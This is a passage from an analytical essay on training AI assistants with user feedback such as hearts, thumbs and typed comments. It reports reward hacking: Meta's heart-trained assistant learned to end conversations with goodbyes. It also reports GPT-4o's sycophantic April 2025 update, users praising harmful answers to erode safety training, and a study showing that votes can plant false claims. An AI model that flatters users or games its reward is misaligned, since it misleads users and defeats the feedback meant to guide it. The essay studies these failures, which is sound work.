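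Typed comments usually contain more information than button presses, and the assistant reads them and can respond at once. But developers can reduce them to the same kind of label as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down by treating the answer before a compliment as good and the answer before a complaint as bad.

In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues annotated by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, and praise was rare. To study more conversations, they had a language model find the feedback. For each collection, they then used software to compare the toxicity of 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to a complaint and 1,000 chosen at random.

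In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. Liu and colleagues read some of these requests and found that users tended to praise an assistant for answering a request it should have refused. In the LMSYS collection, many of these users were trying to get around the assistant's safety training, and praised it to encourage it to do harmful tasks.

This kind of praise is a form of steering. Other users who praised a harmful answer may have sincerely thought it was good. The two kinds of praise are hard to tell apart, and a model that learns from either will become more willing to help with harmful requests. Filtering out such requests before training would deal with both.

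The evidence for a general link between praise and toxicity is weak. The difference was small, and Liu and colleagues don't count how many users praised an assistant in order to manipulate it. In the fully annotated conversations, human annotators also agreed with only 26 per cent of their feedback detector's praise labels. Random mistakes would make the true difference look smaller, but the detector's mistakes may not have been random.

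The two groups of users also gave praise after different kinds of requests. Liu and colleagues scored requests on qualities such as specificity, complexity and creativity. On the LMSYS site, requests that led to praise scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen requests. In WildChat, requests that led to praise averaged 0.33, slightly above the random average of 0.31. A developer who had studied only WildChat might have concluded that praise indicates a good answer to a demanding request.

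Refusals explained few of the complaints. In every group, refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the answers, and they were about as common before praise as before complaints.

### Is typed feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the feedback could improve a model. They fine-tuned two small language models in several ways and had GPT-4 grade the results on two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, while WildBench has longer and harder ones taken from real users. These are the scores for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat conversations:

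| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour answers that led to praise, avoid those that led to complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| Imitate a stronger model's answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| Imitate its answers to requests that had led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, but the stronger model also saw the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The second row is the closest to learning from thumbs, because it uses only whether the feedback was positive or negative. Training this way made little difference on the easier questions and lowered the score on the harder ones. Showing the stronger model what users had complained about gave the best result on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions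 less closely. The results are mixed, since the other small model, Mistral-7B, gained from the praise-and-complaint labels on both tests when they came from WildChat. Liu and colleagues concluded that feedback of this kind is noisy.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the automated judges instead. They asked two language models to revise flawed answers, with and without feedback, and checked how often each fixed the flaw. In one experiment they planted errors in 2,000 answers to difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a program, and wrote feedback explaining the correction. In the other they used 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

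| Source of the flaw | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted error | Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaint | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaint | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

(For the smaller model and planted errors, they also give figures of 49.2 and 80.8 per cent. The gain is large on either count.)

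Much vaguer feedback also helped. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues told the models only that the answer was wrong, the larger model fixed 89.7 per cent of the planted errors, about 3 points more than without feedback, and the smaller one fixed 59.5 per cent, about 10 points more. Such feedback is roughly what a thumbs-down would convey if people pressed it only on wrong answers.

They then showed pairs of revisions to a strong language model and asked which was better. They focused on pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the flaw, so that the right choice was clear. For the larger model's revisions, the judge chose correctly in 54.6 per cent of the cases with planted errors and 34 per cent of those with real complaints. For the smaller model's revisions, it did so in 80.9 and 54 per cent. (A verdict of "tie" counted as wrong.)

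When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96 per cent of the time. It did worse when the revisions also differed in style, and on errors that the larger model had failed to find by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that models are poor judges of the problems they can't solve, which are the ones where a user's help is most valuable. If so, an audit that uses a language model to check users' complaints may record a correct complaint as noise.

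The experiment with planted errors is good evidence that accurate complaints help a model correct an answer. It can't show how often real complaints are accurate, because the feedback was written by a language model that knew what the error was. The experiment with real complaints addresses that question more directly but is much less reliable. It counted an answer as fixed if the revision did what the user had asked, and a model that has seen the request will do better at that whether or not the user was right. When people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, their agreement with it was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

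The criticism of automated judges weakens part of the earlier study. Liu and colleagues had also compared answers directly, and in the LMSYS data their reward model preferred answers written with the complaint in view only 19 per cent of the time. This rose to 48 per cent when the reward model could see the complaint too, so much of the apparent failure came from judging the answer without knowing what the user wanted. Even at 48 per cent, though, those answers did no better than the ones they were compared with. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their results to carry over to training, but they did not train a model, so they haven't shown that better judges would reverse the poor scores on WildBench. They also removed all praise from their data, so their results don't apply to users who praise an assistant for harmful answers.

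Both teams accept that many comments are unsuitable for training a model that serves everyone. After removing praise, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model decide whether each real comment would apply to every user who asked the same question. It accepted 47.9 per cent, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of its decisions agreed with 86 per cent of them. The rejected comments included requests like one from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. That comment is useful for the next answer to the same person, but a model trained on it would learn to give vegan recipes to users who hadn't asked for them.

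The filter works because users explain themselves in typed comments. If the same person had only pressed thumbs-down, the log would contain a pasta recipe and a 0, just as it would if the recipe had been wrong.

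## Chat assistants trained on user reactions

An audit can find suspicious presses in a log, but finding out how they affect an assistant requires training one on them and giving it to users. Han and colleagues did this at Meta with the heart button. Theirs is the clearest case in which we can trace a button's second meaning from the people who pressed it, through the learned reward, to a model's behaviour.

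### Why Meta chose the heart

Meta's app recorded hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, correlated with long-term satisfaction and had "unambiguous sentiment". They admit that choosing a signal often begins with "vibes".

To check whether reactions were linked to satisfaction, the study compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later. It measured the odds of returning, meaning the chance that a user returns divided by the chance that they don't. Users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of returning. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5 per cent higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7 per cent lower odds. If half of new users normally return, an 8 per cent rise in the odds means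 that about 52 per cent do.

That is a small difference for such a large change in how often people press the heart, given that only one answer in a thousand gets one. The answers also may not have caused it. The analysis controlled for how many messages and image requests people sent on their first day, but not for how much they already enjoyed chatting with an AI, which could make them both press hearts and come back. The live test could have shown whether earning more hearts keeps users, but Han and colleagues report no retention figures for it.

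A heart reaction was a fairly unambiguous sign of positive feeling, since people rarely press a heart when they are angry, but it didn't show what the user felt positive about. The user may have loved the answer or the whole conversation, or may just have been leaving on good terms. Hearts clustered in chats where people bonded with the assistant, asked for recommendations or worked on personal writing.

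Han and colleagues did test a different worry, that hearts come from unrelated conversations while annotators compare two answers to the same message. They took a public set of answer pairs, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3 per cent less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the pairs. But all the labels in this experiment concerned helpfulness, so it shows only that single labels can teach a model to rank answers when the labels share a meaning, and hearts did not.

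### What the live test found

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to the predicted heart reaction. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the predicted heart | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
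| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain is well supported, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 37 per cent. The moderate version's interval, 0.7 to 19 per cent, barely excludes zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated each message as an independent trial, although one enthusiastic user can send many messages and give many hearts. Allowing for this could make the moderate gain indistinguishable from chance.

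The reported loss of helpfulness was 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These figures come from the helpfulness reward model, which scored answers to a fixed set of prompts, and not from people in the live test. The percentages also mean little, because adding the same number to every score would change them without changing which answers the model prefers. The differences between scores are more informative. If the scores are on the scale used in training, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 per cent of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52 per cent of the time.

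The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The length of answers changed by no more than 2 per cent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Much of this increase may reflect sincere liking, since people who come for company could well prefer a warmer companion.

### How the assistant learned to say goodbye

The goodbyes are harder to explain that way. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. After training, the answers that the reward model scored highly were often farewells. The assistant then said "bye" nearly three times as often in the moderate version as in the baseline, and nearly four times as often in the aggressive one. Both versions also ended their answers with about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

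In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version replied with a goodbye each time. Han and colleagues saw this most often when a message was unclear or contained no instruction. They report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, meaning that it didn't repeat its goodbyes, but it seems to have had a milder form of the same problem. In one of their examples comparing it with the baseline, it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day, while the baseline asked how it could help.

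Goodbyes were correlated with a doubled rate of hearts, and training on those hearts made the assistant say goodbye more often. Normally, a user says they are leaving, the assistant says goodbye, and the user presses the heart. The user's decision to leave leads to both the goodbye and the heart, so a goodbye to someone who wants to keep talking may not get a heart. The reward model could have learned this difference, because its input included the user's messages. But if the assistant seldom said goodbye at the wrong moment before this training, the data would have contained few examples of unwanted goodbyes.

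The helpfulness reward, with a weight of 0.7, did not prevent misplaced goodbyes. One likely reason is that each reward had its own set of prompts. On the prompts set aside for hearts, training favoured answers based only on the predicted heart. The helpfulness reward could discourage misplaced goodbyes only on other prompts, where they may have been less common. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a predicted heart only if the answer also scores well on helpfulness, but they did not try this. Instead, they limited the problem by keeping the heart's weight low.

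Answers containing the word "bye" can account for only a few of the extra hearts. Their share rose by about 2.1 percentage points in the aggressive version. If each of those answers was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, the total would rise by about 2 per cent, but the observed rise was 28 per cent. The drop in follow-up questions suggests that the assistant often closed conversations without saying "bye". In one example, the higher-scoring reply to an unhappy user dropped the question "What's on your mind?" and added reassurance and a list of resources. The count of "bye" is a better indicator of what the model had learned than of how many hearts it gained.

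The evidence about users' motives is the weakest part of the argument. Han and colleagues inferred from the messages that people were closing conversations, but did not ask them. Some users may have sincerely liked the farewell. But liking a farewell doesn't mean wanting the next conversation to end sooner, so the reward was misleading either way.

### A correlation of 0.95

Before training on hearts, Han and colleagues tested whether the reward model could predict what users would do. They had it score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them trained to earn hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when Meta had tested those versions on users. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block the release of any model likely to earn fewer hearts.

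This is strong evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but it only compares predicted hearts with actual hearts. If a third of hearts are farewells, a version that says goodbye more will get a higher predicted score and also receive more hearts, so the points will lie just as close to the line. The same would be true even if most people pressed the heart sarcastically, provided they were sarcastic about the same kinds of answer as before.

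The predicted score was 18 per cent higher for the moderate version than for the baseline, and 33 per cent higher for the aggressive one. Both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the actual change in hearts in the live test. The prediction was therefore about right even for the aggressive version, which kept saying goodbye in response to gibberish. A company that used only this score to approve releases would have rated that version the best of the three.

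A second test has the same limitation. On 5,000 later conversations, the reward model had a 0.85 chance of ranking a random hearted answer above a random unhearted one. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, even though factual answers were among those users typically hearted. Han and colleagues sensibly concluded that the model was useful mainly for tone. They recommend combining it with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive manner.

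### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into a related problem with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

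Besides adding the thumbs reward, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 0.4. With any one change, the candid answer still wins by 0.6, so engineers who tested the changes separately would have found nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

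News coverage simplified this account. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025), the problem seemed to stem from the thumbs buttons. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory could also make sycophancy worse in some cases. To find out how much the thumbs feedback contributed, OpenAI would need to train the same model without that feedback, and it mentions no such comparison.

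It is also unclear how new the practice was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, described thumbs as one of the user signals the company used to teach its models, as if this were routine. The fuller account describes the reward based on thumbs as an addition made in this update. These descriptions can both be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs in some other way, such as to choose training examples.

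Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs, much as Meta did with hearts. Lambert thinks this model proved too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning on several rewards will optimize the simplest one. That would fit what happened at Meta, where a cheerful tone was easier to produce than a better answer. But OpenAI has not described the thumbs reward in enough detail to confirm Lambert's account.

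Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model, and the results suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could have supported them, and it released the model because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on the thumbs reward because thumbs were one of the things it measured. A model trained to get thumbs-up should get more of them in a test, whether or not its answers are better. Meta's 0.95 correlation was circular in the same way. The expert testers judged the model separately, and they turned out to be right.

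### Honest approval of agreeable answers

Both companies trained assistants on button feedback, and both assistants ended up pleasing people in the wrong way, but the two groups of users probably meant different things by their clicks. Most of the ChatGPT users who were flattered probably gave honest but biased ratings.

The A/B test gives some support to this reading. Besides thumbs, OpenAI looked at which of two side-by-side answers users preferred and at how people used the model. Users have less reason to choose between two answers as a way of saying thanks or goodbye. If they also preferred the new model in these comparisons, they did like its answers. However, OpenAI reports only that the overall results were good and gives no separate figures for each measure.

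John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, also points to bias. In a remark that Lambert quotes, he says that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant will enjoy hearing that it is, while a stranger who reads the exchange has nothing to gain from the compliment. Everyone who presses a thumb in ChatGPT is judging an answer to their own prompt. The ratings of worrying conversations with Claude, described in the previous section, fit this pattern.

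Some of the thumbs-up may still have been thanks, encouragement or a way of ending a chat. Lambert has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up, and finds thumbs-down easier to understand because people press it in frustration. OpenAI has not said whether anyone read a sample of the conversations to learn what users meant, as Han and colleagues did with hearts. On the present evidence, honest approval better explains most of what went wrong, though repurposing may have contributed an unknown amount.

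In the Meta case, the assistant learned to end conversations because some users sent hearts to say goodbye, and it also learned to be warmer from users who reacted because they enjoyed a warm tone.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, so it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if the company measures that satisfaction directly. Choosing buttons that correlate with satisfaction would be less reassuring, since Meta chose the heart partly because people who pressed it were more likely to return.

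### Did downvotes stop ChatGPT speaking Croatian?

A story has also spread that a GPT model stopped speaking Croatian because Croatian users had given so many of its answers a thumbs-down. There is much less evidence for this story than for the news about thumbs-up.

The story goes back at least to a post on X by georgejrjrjr. The site frontpage, which mirrors the programmers' forum Hacker News, lists the post under the heading "GPT model stopped speaking Croatian". The ID in the post's link dates it to 30 April 2025, two days after OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic update. *Lost in Translation*, an article by the translation company Ciklopea, later repeated the claim and the explanation about downvotes without giving a source, calling it "a popular story from the AI community".

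Neither the listing nor the article includes a measurement, a log or a statement from OpenAI. OpenAI's long account of the April update, published two days after the post, doesn't mention Croatian. This evidence shows that people were telling the story by the end of April 2025, but not that any model stopped using Croatian, let alone why.

Differences in how strictly users rate answers could lead a chat assistant to switch languages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Croatian users press thumbs-down on 3 per cent of answers and English speakers on 1 per cent, only because the Croatian users are stricter. This would do no harm if the reward model only compared Croatian answers with one another. But nearly all answers to Croatian users are in Croatian, so it is hard to separate the effect of the users from the effect of the language in the training data. If the reward model links the extra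 thumbs-down to the language, an English answer to a Croatian question will get a higher score than a Croatian one. The policy could then raise its reward by answering Croatian users in English.

Even then, Croatian users would have repurposed the button only if they were using thumbs-down to object to something other than the responses, such as the company or its prices. If the model's Croatian was poor, they used the button as intended, and the model avoided complaints without learning better Croatian. If they were just stricter, they gave a thumbs-down for smaller faults than other users did.

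There are also simpler explanations for what users may have seen. Ciklopea notes that language models have less high-quality training material in Croatian and often mix it with Serbian, Bosnian and Slovenian. Even if downvotes had no effect, a user who got an answer in the wrong South Slavic language might well say that ChatGPT had stopped speaking Croatian.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains a later incident, in which its models began using metaphors about goblins and other creatures unusually often. The company traced the habit in part to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which it had unknowingly given high rewards to such metaphors, and the habit then spread. So a model can pick up a strange habit from a reward without any misuse of the thumbs buttons. Showing that Croatian downvotes were to blame would require a similar investigation, starting with the rate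 of thumbs-down in each language.

### What companies now do with presses

The damage a misread press can do depends on where a company uses it. In reinforcement learning, the policy can search for whatever earns the reward. Han and colleagues ran about 10,000 training steps, each with 128 prompts and four candidate answers per prompt, or roughly five million answers across the three rewards. With that many answers, training can find and reinforce even a rare goodbye. Using the same score only to choose between ten finished models carries far less risk, because none of them has been trained to exploit it.

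Selecting training examples, as Meta did with predicted thumbs-up for its character chatbots, falls between these two uses. A farewell could still be selected because users liked it, but the model would not develop new ways to say goodbye over thousands of training steps.

In its account of the April update, OpenAI mostly promised changes to what happens after training, and did not promise to stop using thumbs as a reward. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model, and block a release over its behaviour even if the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users try models early and comment on them. These measures could catch a bad result from any reward, including one based on misread buttons, but only if someone notices the behaviour or has a test for it.

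Thumbs-down can also be more useful for monitoring a model than for training it. A user who dislikes a new version's personality might protest by giving a thumbs-down to a correct answer about train times. A sudden rise in such presses after a release is a fair warning to the team that users object to something. But if the same press were used as a reward, it would teach the model that the train times were wrong, or at least that it should have answered differently.

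Coding assistants can also learn from whether an edit remains in the user's code, a signal Cursor uses. People have little reason to keep a bad edit out of politeness, so this signal should be less open to social uses than a heart. It can still mislead, for example when a programmer deletes a correct edit after changing plans. Frequent releases add another risk. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise that its update had gone wrong, and a company that ships a retrained model every five hours could release nine more versions in that time.

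## Experiments on how people use feedback to steer a learner

A company that trains on feedback from heart or thumb buttons has to guess what its users were trying to do. Experimenters know the aim because they ask people to teach a machine a particular behaviour, so they can compare the feedback people give with the feedback the learning algorithm was designed for. The two often differ, even when everyone is trying to help.

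### Rewards that point ahead

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game from the MIT Media Lab in which players teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. In the original version, players could only reward or punish Sophie as it tried things with the objects in the kitchen, and the game ended when Sophie could bake the cake by itself. Sophie used reinforcement learning, which normally treats a reward as a judgment of what the learner has just done. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) used the game to test whether people's rewards fit that assumption.

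*Experiments in socially guided machine learning* reports that players often used rewards to guide what Sophie did next, as well as to judge what it had just done, and that they changed their behaviour as they formed an idea of how it learned. Some rewards also seem to have been meant as encouragement. Suppose a player sees Sophie turn towards the flour and gives a reward to mean "yes, pick that up". The algorithm credits the reward to the turn, so Sophie may learn to turn towards the flour and leave it on the shelf.

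The mismatch didn't stop people from teaching the task. According to CogSci Summaries, a site with notes on research papers, 17 of the 18 players in the first experiment got Sophie to bake the cake. In the second experiment, some players could only give feedback, while others had a separate way to guide Sophie's next action. Guidance improved learning, and MIT Media Lab's *Sophie’s Kitchen* page says more generally that an agent designed around people's teaching habits learned "more quickly and effectively". This doesn't show that the rewards themselves became easier to interpret. Players who can guide Sophie have less reason to use rewards for pointing ahead, but they also give it extra information, and either could speed up learning. (A later section discusses splitting a button as a remedy.)

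### A loop that pays better than going home

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, designed a task in which the algorithm's assumption does harm, although it rarely kept Sophie from learning to bake. People had to teach a virtual dog to walk home across a three-by-three garden of tiles, from the bottom left to the house at the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are flowerbed.

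A teacher could think of a reward in two ways. It could be a payment, which the dog will try to collect as often as possible, or a message that the last step was correct. If the task has only one step, both lead to the same feedback. With several steps they can conflict, as an owner finds who gives +1 for every correct move and −1 for every wrong one, and counts leaving the flowerbed as correct:

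| Move | What the dog does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Follows the path | +1 |
| Up | Follows the path | +1 |
| Right | Follows the path | +1 |
| Down | Steps into the flowerbed | −1 |
| Down | Stays in the flowerbed | −1 |
| Left | Returns to the path, where it started | +1 |
| Total | | +2 |

Each reward is fair as a comment on the move, but together they reward the dog for walking in circles. Going straight home earns +4 and ends the day. One circuit followed by the walk home earns +6, two circuits earn +8, and with no time limit the dog does best by never going home. Circling can still be better when later rewards count for less. If each reward is worth 10 per cent less than the same reward one move earlier, circling forever is worth about 4.1 at the outset and going straight home about 3.4.

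An owner who thought of rewards as payments would make sure this loop wasn't worth repeating. Giving only 0.3 for each correct step, for example, would change the loop's total from +2 to −0.8. Ho and colleagues therefore tested whether people leave such loops in their feedback. In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online rated every possible move on the grid, each made by a different dog, on a slider that ran from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Their average feedback for the six moves in the table totaled +1.20. The researchers also asked them which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. By a test that used those answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating.

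Participants also meant different things by a reward, even though they had the same slider and instructions. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, roughly like the owner in the table. Another 16 used rewards to show where the dog was allowed to walk. They rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect rewards by walking back and forth.

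Three further experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that responded to the feedback over ten game days. Some learners maximised reward, and others treated the feedback as evidence of which route the teacher had in mind. Both kinds learned to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably went into the house. A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong turns could train every type of learner, so the failure came from combining human feedback with reward maximisation. Learners that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task worse.

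People did not cut their rewards when a learner began to exploit the rewards. In one of the three experiments, they gave slightly more to the type of learner that was best at exploiting them. The pattern was much the same when the learner was a four-year-old boy and the rewards were praise. But ten days of at most ten moves each gave people little time to notice a problem. In a separate experiment, the dog walked the correct route perfectly for seven days. The rewards people gave gradually shrank, and the circuit's total fell to 0.19, which could not be distinguished from zero. Some loops may therefore stop yielding a net reward because people stop praising what a learner already does well.

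Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one. If people interpret punishment as a message when they receive it, they may also use it as one when they teach.

The teachers in these experiments used rewards sensibly, and the mismatch came from assuming that a learner should collect as many as possible. That makes it somewhat different from a heart used to say goodbye. The mismatch matters most for systems that add up rewards over many steps. Meta's heart-trained assistant was rewarded for one answer at a time, so it could not gain from a loop of this kind. An assistant trained to get as many thumbs-up as possible over a whole conversation might, for example by making small mistakes and collecting a thumbs-up for each correction.

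### What silence means to different trainers

Most users of an app don't press any feedback buttons, and a learning system has to interpret their silence somehow. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and ignore the rest, so a dog can take the lack of a treat as disapproval. If a trainer only ever scolds, silence means approval.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, looked at which of these habits people have. They classified 227 sessions in which online participants trained a virtual agent, according to whether the trainer responded more than half the time to correct actions and to incorrect ones:

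| Habit | Responds to correct actions | Responds to incorrect actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Usually | Seldom | 125 |
| Balanced | Usually | Usually | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | Seldom | Usually | 6 |
| Inactive | Seldom | Seldom | 3 |

In more than half of the sessions, then, silence was a mild form of criticism. Loftin and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let *μ*₊ be the probability that a trainer stays silent after an action they think is correct, *μ*₋ the same for an action they think is incorrect, and *ε* the probability that they misjudge the action. Then

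P(silence | correct) = (1 − *ε*)*μ*₊ + *εμ*₋

P(silence | incorrect) = *εμ*₊ + (1 − *ε*)*μ*₋.

A reward-focused trainer with *μ*₊ = 0.1 and *μ*₋ = 0.9 who misjudges 5 per cent of actions stays silent after 14 per cent of correct actions and 86 per cent of incorrect ones. If correct and incorrect actions were equally likely beforehand, a learner should infer from silence an 86 per cent chance that its action was wrong. A balanced trainer with both values at 0.1 stays silent after 10 per cent of actions of either kind, so the learner should conclude nothing from silence.

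Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model, one of which infers the trainer's habit during training. Both could learn from less feedback than algorithms that treat feedback as a number to maximise. This is good evidence that a learner should interpret silence when the trainer is watching every action.

In a chat app, one user's silence is almost no evidence about one answer, because hearts are so rare that silence follows nearly every answer, appreciated or not. People swiping through a feed may also press nothing for very different reasons than people training a dog.

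### Users who stop rewarding what they like

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues tested learning from feedback outside the laboratory. Their software agent, also called Cobot, ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people chatted as characters they had invented and came and went as they pleased. Every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people, starting a word game or staying silent. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

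Average reward normally rises when reinforcement learning succeeds, but Cobot's fell. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users' preferences changed, because they enjoyed novelty and grew tired of tricks they had once liked, and that users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot once it behaved as they wished.

The best evidence for the second explanation comes from two of the most dedicated trainers. One of them, User M, loved the word game, and Cobot learned to choose it for that user 99 per cent of the time. Both trainers gave less feedback as the months passed, even though Cobot had learned what they wanted. Across all users, total feedback, including both rewards and punishments, also fell. If people had simply turned against Cobot, one would expect more punishments in place of the missing rewards. Boredom could still explain part of the decline, because bored users may also stop giving feedback,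 and there was no non-learning Cobot for comparison.

An engineer who saw only the average reward would probably have withdrawn a system that was learning well. People similarly praised Ho and colleagues' virtual dog less as it became reliable. This semantic drift is inherent in teaching, because an early reward can mean "do this" and the teacher has less reason to repeat it once the learner has learned the lesson.

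Cobot also received rewards unrelated to the action being trained. Some users rewarded it for a good answer when they spoke to it, but the software credited that reward to whatever Cobot had last done on its own initiative. Isbell and colleagues also counted some ordinary social commands as weaker feedback, with a hug as a reward and a spank as a punishment, even when people used them playfully.

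A few people did most of the teaching. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while User M gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of all the feedback. Isbell and colleagues had expected this, and had Cobot learn separate preferences for each user and combine those of whoever was in the room. User M's taste for word games therefore shaped Cobot's behaviour mainly when User M was there.

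### Telling people what the algorithm learns from

Sophie's players adjusted their rewards as they worked out how Sophie learned. Cen and colleagues tested whether people do the same with a recommender by changing only what participants believed about the algorithm. They built a music player with like, dislike and skip buttons, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people recruited online. Each person had two five-minute sessions, and in both the music player picked songs at random from a fixed collection, whatever the listener did.

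Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told a second group that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and gave a third group no such information. The first group pressed like or dislike 11.7 times on average, and the second 6.4 times. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, the first group made about three more presses than the uninformed group, and the second about three fewer.

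Average listening time did not differ significantly between the groups. People who believed listening time counted seemed to vary it more, staying longer on some songs and leaving others sooner, as they would if they were using it to signal their preferences. But this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Pressing a button takes less effort than sitting through a song, so it isn't surprising that people adjusted their presses more readily.

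The experiment also led half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and the rest to believe that the study was about the general public's taste in music. Those who expected recommendations pressed like or dislike 3.6 more times, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more to learn from.

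Participants may simply have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that likes fell even though the instructions about listening time didn't mention them. This only partly answers the objection, because a person who hears that time now counts for more can easily work out that likes count for less. The promise of recommendations is better evidence against it, since each participant heard only one version of the study's purpose and had nothing to compare it with. However, if people pressed the buttons more to improve their own recommendations, learning that likes count should have had a larger effect on those who expected recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no strong evidence of this interaction.

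The experiment measured how often people pressed feedback buttons, not whether they pressed them truthfully. Someone who learns that likes matter may remember to like the songs they enjoy, which gives the algorithm more accurate information. Others may press "like" on a song they hate to get more of its genre, as one participant did. Cen and colleagues could not count these two kinds of likes separately because they did not know which songs people enjoyed.

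Even honest extra presses make comparisons risky. The songs and the algorithm were the same for everyone, yet a sentence or two of explanation produced a difference of about 80 per cent in presses. A company that adds a note saying "your likes shape your feed" could see likes rise sharply without having improved anything. Cen and colleagues also raise the possibility that a new algorithm may attract more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are trying to correct it, in which case a company that chooses between two algorithms by counting likes would pick the wrong one.

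All these participants wanted the learner to serve them better, but a person with other aims can use the same buttons. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that votes from an ordinary account can plant false claims in a language model later trained on them. The study used small open models and simulated feedback logs, so it shows a weakness in this kind of training but doesn't show that anyone has exploited it in a commercial assistant.

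### From recruited trainers to people using an app

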